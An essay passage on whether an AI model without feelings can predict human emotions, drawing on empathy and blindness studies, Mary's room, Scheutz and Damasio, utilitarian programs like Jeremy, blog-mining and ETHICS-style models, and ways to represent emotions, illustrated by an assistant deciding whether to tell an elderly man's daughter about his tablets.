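Researchers have also temporarily dulled people's pain to see whether they respond less to the pain of others, with conflicting results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that hypnosis that reduced people's own pain also reduced their brain responses to other people's pain. Its introduction also suggests that people who have lacked pain from birth may have developed differently, which would make them a poor guide to how everyone else judges pain in others. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45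 people had a sham painkilling gel applied to the right hand. The gel did not reduce their ratings of the pain in pictures of injured right hands or the activity in the brain regions of interest. If people judge each other's pain through their own bodily responses, the gel should probably have made some difference.

All of this concerns observers who have feelings of their own. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* quotes the pain researcher Marco Loggia, who wanted to know how a man can understand menstrual pain, or how anyone can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. He expected the answer to lie in the same brain regions that the patients used. A program has no such regions and no experience of grief or rejection to draw on, so it would have to rely on what people have told it.

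### Learning colour from talk

People born blind have to rely on others in this way for what they know about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports an experiment by Judy Kim and colleagues with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. When the researchers asked for a common colour of a banana, only half of the blind participants said yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones.

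The two groups were much closer when they reasoned about colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. They also made similar judgements about objects from an imaginary island, which nobody in either group could have seen, including a green gem that the islanders used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals around the house. When asked why objects such as stop signs have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter mentioned visibility.

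The blind participants understood why things have their colours better than they knew what those colours were, perhaps because sighted people seldom tell each other that bananas are yellow. Similarly, a program that learned about feelings from conversation and books might miss whatever everybody finds too obvious to mention.

In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan studied how such knowledge gets into language. They used ratings that other researchers had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people in New Zealand, and added ratings from 130 sighted Americans. Everyone had rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, happy to sad, and calm to angry. The blind participants agreed with each other somewhat less than the sighted ones (0.35 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the two groups' average ratings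 were very similar.

Van Paridon and Lupyan then tried to predict these answers with a program trained only on American fiction. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words that appear near it. Subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction that runs from cold to hot. The cosine of the angle between that direction and the vector for "blue" is the program's estimate of how hot blue is. When an estimate was one standard deviation higher, sighted people's ratings were about 0.40 standard deviations higher and blind people's were about 0.33 higher.

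Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from the scales, such as a sentence about lips turning blue with cold, made no real difference to the program's predictions. Deleting sentences with linking words, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the predictions a good deal, more than another deletion that removed far more of the text. One of the sentences from which the program learned most about blue described cold seaside air with a fishy smell and did not mention blue.

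This program was the only subject in these studies with no experiences to draw on. It still predicted, with modest accuracy, where colours fall on scales such as happy to sad, but placing red nearer to "angry" is far from predicting how ashamed Omar will be on Tuesday. The program also depended on writers who could see colours. Similarly, a program without feelings can learn about humiliation from people who have been humiliated, provided they talk or write about it.

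What blind people learn from talk tends to be weaker or coarser than what sighted people learn by looking. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked that question of 46 people who lost their sight before age three and 46 sighted people. Their statistics correspond to 42 of the sighted and 31 of the blind choosing red. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agree that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows. If feelings are like this, an assistant might know that Omar would rather have a private word than a call to his daughter, but have trouble when the options are more alike, such as a call to Lena and a call to his doctor.

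### Mary and the black-and-white room

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including what the light from a ripe tomato does to a person's eyes and brain and how this leads the person to say "that's red". One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would learn something new, which is what it is like to see red, and concluded that physical science leaves out some facts.

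Philosophers still argue about that conclusion, which Jackson later gave up. But even if his first view was right, Mary in the story could predict, before leaving the room, what anyone would say or do on seeing any colour, including which paint they would call cheerful. In 1982 Jackson also believed that the felt quality of an experience has no effect on the physical world. If he was right about that, learning what red is like could not have improved her predictions about behaviour.

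Suppose a second Mary has never been humiliated but knows every physical fact about people who have. She can predict that if the assistant calls Lena, Omar will go quiet, stop answering his phone for a week, and say years later that he would have given up a lot to avoid it. On Jackson's original view, she still doesn't know what it will be like for him. One could object that she therefore knows how he will behave but not how bad it will be. But Lena has only felt her own humiliation, not her father's, and has to infer from his behaviour and his similarity to her that his is much the same.

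The philosopher David Lewis thought that Mary gains no new facts when she leaves the room, only abilities, such as being able to imagine red. This offers limited reassurance to someone building an assistant, because Jackson's Mary can do without imagination only if she has a complete science of colour vision, and nobody has a complete science of humiliation. For anyone who knows only some of the facts, imagining an experience may be a useful shortcut, but presumably not one available to an assistant without feelings. It is unclear from the story how many facts a predictor needs to make up for this.

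### Scheutz's case for machines with feelings

In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* (2012), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues that a system that can recognise people's feelings and respond to them appropriately will "ultimately" need affective processes of its own. He does not think recognition alone requires them. A program can read emotions in faces, or simplify its screen when a user's skin conductance changes, without having any emotions. He distrusts shallow systems, whose rules lead directly from what they perceive to what they do. Such rules do not cover every case. An assistant with the rule "if the patient cries, console him" would console Omar when he was crying with relief.

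Scheutz wants a deep model instead, one that gets the internal processes of emotion right. That seems reasonable, but the assistant would not have emotions just because it had a deep model of Omar's, in the same way that a meteorologist's computer does not produce rain when it models a storm.

Scheutz has a better argument from time pressure. A utilitarian machine would have to work out the harms and benefits of every possible outcome of every action, and he thinks this is hopeless when it must act quickly. Ready-made rules are fast, but the designers cannot foresee every situation. If Omar collapses while arguing with the assistant about Lena, the assistant has no time to forecast everyone's feelings. Affect could help because it is, at its core, a measure of how good or bad a situation is, and it allows a good enough decision in the time available. Some of these evaluations are social,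 as in empathy, so a machine that had the right ones might often do the right thing as a by-product.

But affect, in Scheutz's sense, need not be felt. He describes affective processes as ways of controlling behaviour, and he lists conscious feeling as one of several features they may or may not have. One of his examples is an operating system that gets "stressed out" when too many users make demands on it and responds by stopping unimportant jobs. In this sense, an assistant that had learned from past trouble to assign a low value to phoning relatives at midnight would have something like affect. Cushman explains our recoil from a stage knife by much the same kind of stored value. So time pressure is a reason to give machines quick evaluations, not feelings. Scheutz grants that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions. A machine could reach them by reasoning alone,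 and a machine with emotions could have bad emotions.

Scheutz's dilemma is about affect that is felt. Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman out of bed, and she shows pain. If the robot does not react, she may conclude that it doesn't care. If it only pretends to feel for her, she may become attached to something that cannot return the attachment, and it or its makers could exploit her. If its feelings are genuine, it may suffer. He concludes that there are moral reasons both for and against giving machines affect.

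Scheutz resolves the dilemma by choosing what he considers the lesser evil, developing machines with genuine affect. Besides the argument from time pressure, he says that building such machines would help scientists test theories of emotion. He also expects complex enough machines to develop emotions whether or not anyone designs them in, much as a computer can get stuck swapping data in and out of memory though nobody planned it. He thinks we should learn how to prevent harmful emotions of this kind. Finally, he says a robot capable of unrequited love could have a two-way relationship with its owner, and he is willing to risk suffering in robots to spare people from one-sided attachments.

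Giving robots feelings is not obviously the lesser evil. Manufacturers can copy a robot, so if one model's feelings went wrong, a great many robots might suffer. A simpler way to avoid one-sided attachments, or at least reduce them, is to make robots that do not act as if they loved anyone. The Andersons would presumably prefer this, since they think it wrong to fool vulnerable people about a robot's feelings. Scheutz doubts that it would work, because people get attached even to robot vacuum cleaners. He may well be right, but people's attachment to machines does not show that a machine has to feel anything to predict what people will feel.

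### Does deciding well require emotion?

Before Scheutz, the computer scientist Rosalind Picard argued in *Affective Computing* (1997) that computers need emotions to make rational decisions. She relied on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes patients who had lost much of their emotion through damage to the front of the brain. They kept making the same bad decisions, or could not decide in a reasonable time.

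The best known of these patients is a man Damasio calls Elliot, who had been successful at work before surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he was still intelligent, but he spent whole afternoons on trivial choices, lost his job and put his savings into a venture that failed. He said that pictures that once would have upset him no longer did. Damasio's explanation is that we normally decide with the help of bodily feelings left over from past experience, which put us off bad options before we have thought them through.

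In laboratory tests, Elliot could think of various ways to handle a social problem and foresee their likely consequences as well as other people could. After one such session, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. So he had lost the ability to choose, but not the ability to predict. His case doesn't support the view that a predictor has to feel something while predicting, though he is not quite a model for the assistant, because he had decades of normal emotion to remember.

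The Andersons reply to Picard and Damasio that evolution may have taken a "circuitous path" to human decision making, and that other rational systems need not follow it. A designer can build a machine to learn from its errors, ignore unpromising options, and decide with limited time and knowledge. This seems right, because damage to a human brain shows what that brain needed. A machine could do the same things by other means, but it must have some way to do them. An assistant that could forecast very well how Omar and Lena would feel, but couldn't turn those forecasts into a choice, would be in Elliot's position.

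### Which predictions survive

A predictor can make many correct predictions about a feeling it has never had. In studies, people who have never felt pain know how bad a dentist's drill is and can see pain in a face. There is much less evidence that a predictor could do this with no feelings at all, because everyone in these studies had many other feelings. That evidence comes mainly from van Paridon and Lupyan's program and from more recent language models, whose test scores are a separate issue.

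The assistant should do best at predicting feelings that people often describe or show. It could learn from books that parents hate it when someone reports on them to their children, and if Omar winced at Lena's name, it could learn something from that too. It is likely to do worse at judging how strong a feeling will be and at noticing what people leave unsaid. If it hears Omar fall in the bathroom, where it has no camera, and he does not cry out, it may underestimate how much the fall hurt him, like the patients watching the gymnast, though unlike them it can ask him.

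## How have programs calculated the effects of actions on feelings?

A program can work out which action would be best for people's feelings without predicting any feelings itself, if someone types in the predictions. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one such program, Jeremy, which follows hedonistic utilitarianism.

### Jeremy's sums

Jeremy's user describes each possible action and names the people it would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and says whether the feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the levels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total.

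The Andersons have also described a fuller version, in which the user enters a probability and how long each feeling would last, for instance in days:

total net pleasure = sum of (intensity × duration × probability) for everyone affected

Suppose Omar's assistant used this formula, and somebody had given it the following invented estimates.

| Action | Feeling | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
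|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Lena now | Omar's humiliation | −2 | 3 | 0.8 | −4.8 |
| | Lena's worry | −1 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| | Lena's relief that somebody told her | +1 | 5 | 0.6 | +3.0 |
| | Omar's suffering if he falls ill | −2 | 10 | 0.02 | −0.4 |
| | Total | | | | −4.0 |
| Talk to Omar first | Omar's embarrassment | −1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| | Lena's hurt if she finds out | −2 | 4 | 0.3 | −2.4 |
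| | Omar's suffering if he falls ill | −2 | 10 | 0.1 | −2.0 |
| | Total | | | | −5.1 |

Both totals are negative, so the assistant would choose the less negative one and tell Lena. But this depends on how long Omar stays humiliated. Each day of humiliation subtracts 1.6 points, and the other three entries for telling Lena add up to +0.8, so the total for d days is 0.8 − 1.6d. That falls below the other option's total of −5.1 once d is more than about 3.7. If the assistant rings Lena on Monday, that was the right choice if Omar gets over it by Thursday, but the wrong one if he broods until Saturday. Even Lena, who has known him all her life, might not be able to predict how long he will take.

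Other estimates matter as much. The verdict changes if the chance that Omar falls ill while the assistant talks to him is below 4.5% instead of 10%. The table also counts illness as ten bad days and leaves out the risk of death. Suppose that waiting adds one percentage point to his risk of dying, and that death would deprive him of five mildly pleasant years. That would add 1 × 1,825 × 0.01, or about 18 points, against talking to him first, more than all the other entries combined.

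The 2006 version has no entry for duration and allows only three likelihoods. If the user rounds each probability to the nearest of the three and enters Lena's worry and relief separately, telling Lena scores −2.3 and talking to Omar first scores −1.6. A 2% and a 10% chance of illness both become 0.2, so Omar's heart no longer affects the scores. The two versions apply the same moral theory and are given the same opinions about Omar and Lena, but they recommend opposite actions.

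Anderson and colleagues think an ideal program might follow the theory better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. But getting the data is still the hard part, and few people would misjudge Omar's case because of an arithmetic mistake. Impartiality would help more, since Lena may well give too much weight to her own worry. But if she fills in the table, her numbers will reflect that bias. The formula also assumes that a −2 for Omar is as bad as a −2 for Lena.

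In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips similarly separates prediction from evaluation. He acknowledges that it is extremely difficult to write a program that predicts what an action will do, but says the ethical part of such a robot is the part that evaluates the resulting situation. For a hedonist, the two tasks overlap, because evaluating the situation in which Lena knows about the tablets requires predicting how pleasant it will be for Omar and Lena.

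The Andersons and Armen thought most ethicists would reject the theory behind Jeremy because it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, so they moved to systems with several duties. When scoring how far an action satisfied or violated a duty, they still considered the intensity and duration of its effects and the number of people affected. They preferred to begin with programs that advise people, partly because such a program can get the information it needs by asking its user.

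### Bentham's longer list

Jeremy Bentham wanted to count more than the program does. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he lists seven features of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it comes), fecundity (the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow), purity (the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow) and extent (how many people it affects).

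Jeremy accounts for extent by adding up pleasures and pains across people. Fecundity and purity don't need their own numbers either, because Bentham's procedure counts the later pleasures and pains along with the first ones. If humiliation led Omar to stop confiding in the assistant, and he then grew lonelier, the user would have to think of his loneliness and add it to the table as another row.

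Propinquity, or how soon a feeling will come, is an odder factor. *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a Lander University page for ethics students, suggests measuring how much a person discounts later pleasures by asking which sums of money at different dates seem equally attractive. One student was indifferent between $1 in a week, $110 in a year and $12,000 in twenty years. An assistant that used these figures to weight Omar's feelings would give a heart attack next year less than a hundredth of the weight of one next week. It seems better to discount a distant feeling only because it is less certain, and its probability already accounts for that.

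Bentham did not expect people to go through the whole process before every moral judgement, but he thought they should keep it in mind and follow it as closely as they could. A computer can easily carry out the whole process, but it needs a source for the numbers.

### Emotion words in Japanese blogs

Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, of Hokkaido University, tried to get them from the public. They assumed that most people judge other people's behaviour correctly, and they expected blogs to record what usually happens after people do various things, including how they feel. Their program takes a short Japanese phrase, such as "stealing a car". Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, describe roughly these steps:

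1. The program splits the phrase into a noun, a particle and a verb, and puts the verb into 15 forms that mean something like "if one steals" or "when one stole".
2. It searches a collection of Japanese blogs, 5.5 billion words long, for each of the 15 resulting phrases and retrieves up to 100 passages for each.
3. It discards repeated sentences and any that are very short or very long.
4. It looks for words from its lists of good and bad consequences, but only after the verb, and it ignores a word if that part of the sentence contains a negation.
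5. It counts the good words against the bad ones. If about two thirds or more are of one kind, it judges the act good or bad accordingly, and otherwise it calls the act ambiguous.

If a sentence says that a man was unhappy for a long time until he married a nice girl, the rule about looking only after the verb keeps his unhappiness from counting against marriage.

The emotion words come from a dictionary that Akira Nakamura compiled from Japanese literature over several decades. He sorted them into joy, anger, sorrow, fear, shame, fondness, dislike, excitement, relief and surprise. According to Rzepka and Araki's *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, dislike has 532 expressions and shame only 65. Rzepka and Araki made a second list for social consequences, such as praise, prizes, scolding and prison. They took the idea from the psychologist Lawrence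 Kohlberg, who thought that children's moral development begins with avoiding punishment.

In *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, Rzepka and Araki (2012) tested an earlier version of the program on 72 acts, including killing a cow, driving after drinking and stopping a war. Seven Japanese people aged 22 to 29, six of them men, rated each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). The researchers treated average ratings between −2.5 and +2.5 as ambiguous. The program's judgments matched the raters' 77% of the time when it counted emotion words and 70.3% of the time when it counted social consequences. These results depended on using only 145 common emotion words, and agreement fell to 40.7% with all 1,677 expressions from the dictionary, many of them old or rare. An older version that used a web search engine instead of the blogs matched the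 raters 55.1% of the time.

The best of these percentages overstate how well the program did, because it often found nothing to count. In a 2013 test with 127 acts, 78.2% of the program's answers using emotion words were right (its precision). But the f-score, which averages precision with the share of all the acts that the program got right (its recall), was only 0.52, which implies a recall of about 39%.

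It is also unclear how well these tests measure the program's ability to predict feelings. The raters judged how ethical each act was, not how anyone would feel about it, and nobody checked what people actually felt. The program doesn't distinguish between the feelings of the person who acts, the victim and a bystander. If a thief wrote that he was delighted to have stolen a car, his delight would count in favour of stealing cars.

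The 2015 version, which introduced the rules about word order and negation, did not do better overall. On 68 acts, its f-score was 0.445, against 0.467 for the earlier program. But it made fewer serious mistakes. The number of acts it called good when the raters called them bad, or the reverse, fell from six to two. It misjudged preventing conception because most of the bloggers who described the consequences were writing about their pets. The other mistake was preventing a war, for which the program found few examples. One blogger had written that it was not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy, and the words "misery" and "tragedy" made preventing a war look bad.

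Rzepka and Araki also wanted to compute Bentham's seven features. In their 2013 design, a word such as "very" before an emotion word adds half a point, and a word such as "a bit" subtracts half a point. Words such as "certainly" and "perhaps" adjust the score for certainty in the same way. A separate program converts expressions of time into days, so "from morning till evening" becomes 0.4582. The researchers had not agreed on how propinquity should affect the score, so they left it out. Their measure of duration mostly captures how long an event lasts, while Jeremy needs to know how long the resulting feeling lasts. For example, a five-minute call to Lena may leave Omar humiliated for days.

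Even if the program reads the bloggers correctly, the bloggers may not be good judges. Rzepka and Araki (2014) raise this worry in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* and propose checking the crowd's beliefs against scientific papers. That might correct a false belief about medicine, but it would do less about a prejudice, such as disgust at foreign nurses, because bloggers who reported disgust could be reporting their feelings truthfully.

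The method would probably not help Omar much. Few bloggers are likely to have written about a machine telling a daughter about her father's tablets, and if the assistant searched for "phoning a daughter" instead, it would presumably find mostly happy calls.

### Weighting victims by empathy

Some programs take the feelings as given and try to reproduce how people weigh them. In about 2015, Wilson and Scheutz did this in *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing someone in front of it.

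In the model, each action leads to a sequence of states, and each state contains facts such as "the trolley is moving" or "one person is dead". Each fact has a utility, u. The model multiplies u by a number m, which is greater than 1 if the fact is a means to the goal, as pushing the man is, and 1 otherwise. The score for an action, which Wilson and Scheutz call its moral expectation, is the sum of m × u over all the facts in all the states. Across six variants of the problem, these scores correlated at 0.949 with how permissible people thought the actions were.

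The researchers then added a weight for empathy, so that each fact contributes m × u × e. The weight e is itself a product of three numbers:

e = cognitive empathy × emotional empathy × prosocial concern

In the model, prosocial concern, which other researchers call empathic concern, is stronger for a two-year-old than for an adult. Affective empathy, which here means emotional empathy, grows with genetic relatedness and equals 1 + c × relatedness, where c is a constant. If c is 2, a stranger's death has its ordinary weight, a cousin's (relatedness 0.125) counts 1.25 times as much and a son's (0.5) twice as much. With this weight, the model's preference for diverting the trolley correlated at 0.85 with the proportion of people who said they would divert it, across cases that varied the age and relatedness of the person on the side track.

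Cognitive empathy in this model is always −1, because Wilson and Scheutz assume that the person on the track feels fear. The model therefore doesn't predict anyone's feelings. They also make prosocial concern negative, so that the two minus signs cancel. They chose the order of the utilities by intuition, and they report that changing this order can have a large effect. They wrote out the sequences of states by hand, because the program that should have generated them was unfinished.

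The high correlations suggest that people give more weight to children and relatives, but not that an assistant should. Relatedness is also a crude measure of closeness, since the formula would give Lena no more emotional empathy for an adopted child than for a stranger. A model like this might help predict what Lena would choose, but an assistant meant to treat Omar and a stranger fairly would have to leave out most of the empathy weights.

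### Moral Coppélia

Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, criticise Rzepka and Araki for relying on average human behaviour, which includes misbehaviour. This is not quite fair, since the blog program counts what follows an act, not how often people do it. Their own program, also called Moral Coppélia, uses four explicit moral goals from medical ethics: autonomy, not doing harm, doing good and justice. To score an action's morality, it multiplies how far the action is believed to serve each goal by that goal's importance, and adds up the results. In six medical cases, it reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists.

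They then combined this with an older program for simulating emotions. In the combined version, the expected satisfaction of an action is a weighted sum of its morality, its usefulness for the agent's own goals, and its expected effect on the agent's emotional state. To calculate the emotional effect, the program stores estimates of how strongly an action produces an emotion, such as 0.6 for shoplifting and excitement. It averages this level with the agent's current excitement, because emotions take time to change. If the agent's excitement is now 0.2 and the two count equally, the expected level is 0.4. An action scores higher when the expected emotions are closer to the agent's desired emotions.

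This program does calculate how an action will change feelings, but the feelings are the agent's own. It was meant to simulate human choices, and people do shoplift for the excitement. Pontier and colleagues tested it with 153 people who estimated how likely they would be to commit a crime in four scenarios. The participants also rated how risky each crime seemed and how bad it would make them feel, and completed a measure of honesty and humility. The researchers fitted the program to half of the data and used it to predict the other half. It predicted better when it combined morality, usefulness and emotion than when it used only some of them.

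The assistant could instead apply the same formula to Omar's feelings. It would need his current level of shame, the level he would like, which is presumably zero, and a belief about how much shame the call would cause him. It could then prefer the action that would leave him closest to how he wants to feel. The belief about the call is the hardest of these to obtain, and the formula doesn't help to find it. In the crime study, the participants themselves estimated how they would feel.

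### Learning to compare situations

By 2020, researchers could train a program to estimate how pleasant a situation would be from a description of it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples of moral judgements, including about 23,000 pairs of situations for a task on utilitarianism. Paid workers wrote the pairs and ranked the two situations in each by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, judging as a typical American would. For instance, eating an apple that turns out to be sour is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent capsule that turns out to be sour. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those that caused much disagreement.

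The researchers then trained language models to give each situation s a score, U(s). If people preferred s₁ to s₂, training reduced the quantity

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This penalty is small when the better situation scores well above the worse one. It is about 0.13 if the better situation scores two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. So the workers only had to say which of two situations was more pleasant, without rating either on a numerical scale.

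The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly on the ordinary test and 67.4% on a harder one, which the researchers had filtered to make superficial cues less useful. Guessing would get 50%. A smaller model, BERT-base, fell from 73.4% to 44.9%, so it probably relied heavily on such cues. GPT-3, which received only a few examples instead of the whole training set, scored 73.7% and 64.8%.

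Hendrycks and colleagues also found some absurd scores from another of their models, RoBERTa-large. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. It scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. It also scored "Everyone on Earth died" higher than a severe car accident. The researchers attributed this to insensitivity to scope, but the task may be part of the reason, because the workers had ranked situations by how pleasant they were for one person. Someone who dies suddenly may suffer less than someone in a bad crash.

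When the researchers described a trolley problem in the first person, their model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and not pulling it at −7.9, which they say is in keeping with utilitarianism. A utilitarian would pull the lever, but a model that had learned how pleasant a situation is for the person in it might score pulling the lever higher because the narrator would feel less guilty, without taking account of the people on the track.

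Unlike Jeremy, a trained model of this kind could compare descriptions of both options from Omar's point of view, one in which his pill dispenser has phoned his daughter and one in which it has asked him what is wrong, and predict which he would probably find more pleasant. But its scores would be unsafe to use in Jeremy's formula because they have no natural zero. Adding ten to every score would leave all the rankings and the training penalty unchanged. Jeremy's formula depends on where zero is because it multiplies each score by a number of days, so another day of a feeling improves the total only if the score is above zero.

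The workers were also observers. They said what a typical American would feel, and Omar may not be typical.

### Asking viewers what they felt

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, asked people about their own feelings instead. They paid workers to watch 61,046 short videos, about 14 seconds long on average, and choose which of 27 emotions each one evoked most strongly. They removed the sound so that people would respond to what happens in a video and not to its soundtrack. About 13 people watched each video and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they felt each emotion they chose. For a second dataset, people ranked a total of 26,670 videos by how pleasant they were.

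The researchers kept the whole spread of answers for each video, which suits a case like Omar's better than a single label would. One video evoked amusement in 79% of answers, surprise in 21%, awkwardness in 14% and empathic pain in 7%. An assistant could be fairly confident about what the next viewer would feel if all the viewers had agreed, but not when they disagree, and the spread lets it distinguish the two cases.

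The main test score uses little of this information. A model's prediction counts as correct if the emotion it ranks highest is among the three strongest in the viewers' answers. A model that ranked amusement highest for the video just mentioned would be correct even if it did not predict that the video would pain anyone. Mazeika and colleagues found that models built to recognise objects and actions could predict viewers' responses with "surprising reliability", though they saw room for improvement.

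Predicting what a spectator will feel is also different from predicting what the person in the video feels. A clip of an old man being told off by a machine might amuse most viewers, and a model that predicted their amusement perfectly would be no use to him. The researchers say that the answers do not accurately represent emotional responses across many cultures or for individuals, and they discourage using the datasets in deployed systems.

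Later researchers have mostly changed how models learn the ETHICS task or how they are tested on it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) treats the utilitarianism task as preference modelling, in which a model learns to score the better of two options higher. This worked significantly better than training a model to imitate good examples, though the two methods did about equally well on the ETHICS tasks with yes-or-no answers. *EALM* (2023) recasts the dataset as questions and answers, because these are closer to ordinary conversation, and adds a new dataset, MP-ETHICS.

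The models of 2020 are out of date. Anyone can now describe Omar's situation to a general-purpose language model and ask how he would feel, without first training a special model. The answer can mention shame, anger and relief instead of giving one score, and the old task cannot test most of it. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), which still uses the task, warns that reducing wellbeing to a single number may miss long-term effects and the variety of people's emotional responses.

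## What must a system represent about emotion?

A single score for how pleasant Omar would find a situation leaves out most of what he might feel when the assistant calls Lena. We can find out what else the assistant has to represent by keeping the call the same, changing one fact about Omar's situation, and seeing whether his feeling changes. If it does, an assistant that cannot take that fact into account will sometimes predict the wrong feeling.

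### Changing one detail at a time

The assistant has to predict what Omar will believe about a call to Lena. The call won't humiliate him if he never finds out about it, and he may be humiliated without any call if he wrongly believes the assistant made one. The assistant also has to predict what he will believe about other people's beliefs, since he may be ashamed only because he thinks Lena now considers him incapable. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, point out that emotions such as guilt and envy depend on beliefs of this kind, and on wishes for things like fairness and a good reputation.

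Omar's feelings also depend on what he expected. Mild annoyance from Lena about the tablets will relieve him if he expected fury and hurt him if he expected sympathy. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) describes experiments in which people judged how someone would feel after a gamble. Their judgements depended on how much the gambler won and how this compared with the gamble's average payout. They thought falling short of the average would affect the gambler more than beating it. These were observers' judgements, but they agree with well-known theories of how people value their own gains and losses.

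Omar's feeling also depends on what he values. The call may humiliate him if he is proud of managing alone, or secretly please him if he is lonely and wishes Lena rang more often.

Omar's reaction can also depend on who caused Lena to find out, even if what she learns is the same. If a fault in the pill dispenser sends her its records, he may be upset, but he has nobody to be angry with, except perhaps the manufacturer. If the assistant chose to tell her, he may be furious with it. If he let the secret slip, he will probably be annoyed with himself.

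How someone feels can also depend on what nearly happened. Omar may mind the call more if he had decided to tell Lena that evening and the assistant called her an hour earlier. Participants in Ong and colleagues' experiments likewise expected a gambler to feel worse after coming close to a better prize.

The assistant also has to predict how long the feeling will last. The right choice under Jeremy's formula depended on how many days Omar stayed humiliated, which we can't learn from the word "humiliated".

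A person may also feel several emotions at once. Scherer and Meuleman (2013), in *Human Emotion Experiences Can Be Predicted on Theoretical Grounds*, asked nearly 6,000 people to recall an emotional event and describe it with one or two of 13 labels. Only 27.6% thought one label was enough. People used all 78 possible pairs except fear with contempt, and some even chose pride with shame. Those who chose joy with fear were often describing dramatic events, such as the birth of a first child. Some people may have chosen two labels because they were unsure which fitted best, or because they felt one emotion after the other rather than both at once.

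Finally, Omar may differ from most people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), 72 Americans rated imagined situations on scales such as how pleasant each would be and how much effort it would take. They often disagreed, but the ways each person differed from the others in one half of the situations largely carried over to the other half (a correlation of 0.66). This suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people, not careless answers. An assistant that predicts what the average 81-year-old would feel may regularly be wrong about Omar, even if it is right about most of its patients.

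### Four ways to represent a feeling

Psychologists have described emotions in several ways, and a program could use any of them as the format for its predictions. Paul Ekman argued for a small set of basic emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. James Russell placed feelings on two scales, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how worked up the person is). Appraisal theorists describe an emotion by how the person evaluates what happened, such as whether it helps or harms their goals and who was responsible. The table shows which of these three formats can express each detail that changed Omar's feeling.

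| What changes the feeling | Basic emotions | Valence and arousal | Appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and expectations | Only through surprise | No | Yes |
| What the person values | No | No | Yes |
| Who caused it, and whether on purpose | Only roughly, through anger | No | Yes |
| What nearly happened | No | No | In some theories |
| How long it lasts | No | Yes, if plotted over time | Seldom |
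| Mixed feelings | Yes, with several labels | Not with a single point | Yes |
| Differences between people | Only in the label | Only in the scores | Yes, if the person's own appraisals are known |

Ekman's usual six labels do not include humiliation, guilt or relief. He later proposed a longer list that includes guilt, shame and relief, but the label "shame" still doesn't specify what Omar is ashamed of. Basic emotions have been most popular with researchers who study faces. But according to *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, databases of faces label an expression angry if most people call it angry, and there is little evidence that such expressions predict what the person will do.

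Valence and arousal are useful for tracking a feeling from hour to hour, but they barely distinguish rage from terror, since both are unpleasant and agitated. Omar may want the assistant to stay with him if he is terrified, but he may want to switch it off if he is enraged.

Appraisals can distinguish rage, fear and sadness. In Klaus Scherer's theory, which he and Meuleman tested, all three follow events that obstruct a person's goals. In rage, somebody else caused the event on purpose and the person has a lot of power to respond. In fear, the person has very little power and the matter is very urgent. In sadness, the person also has very little power, but the event happened by chance and nothing is urgent.

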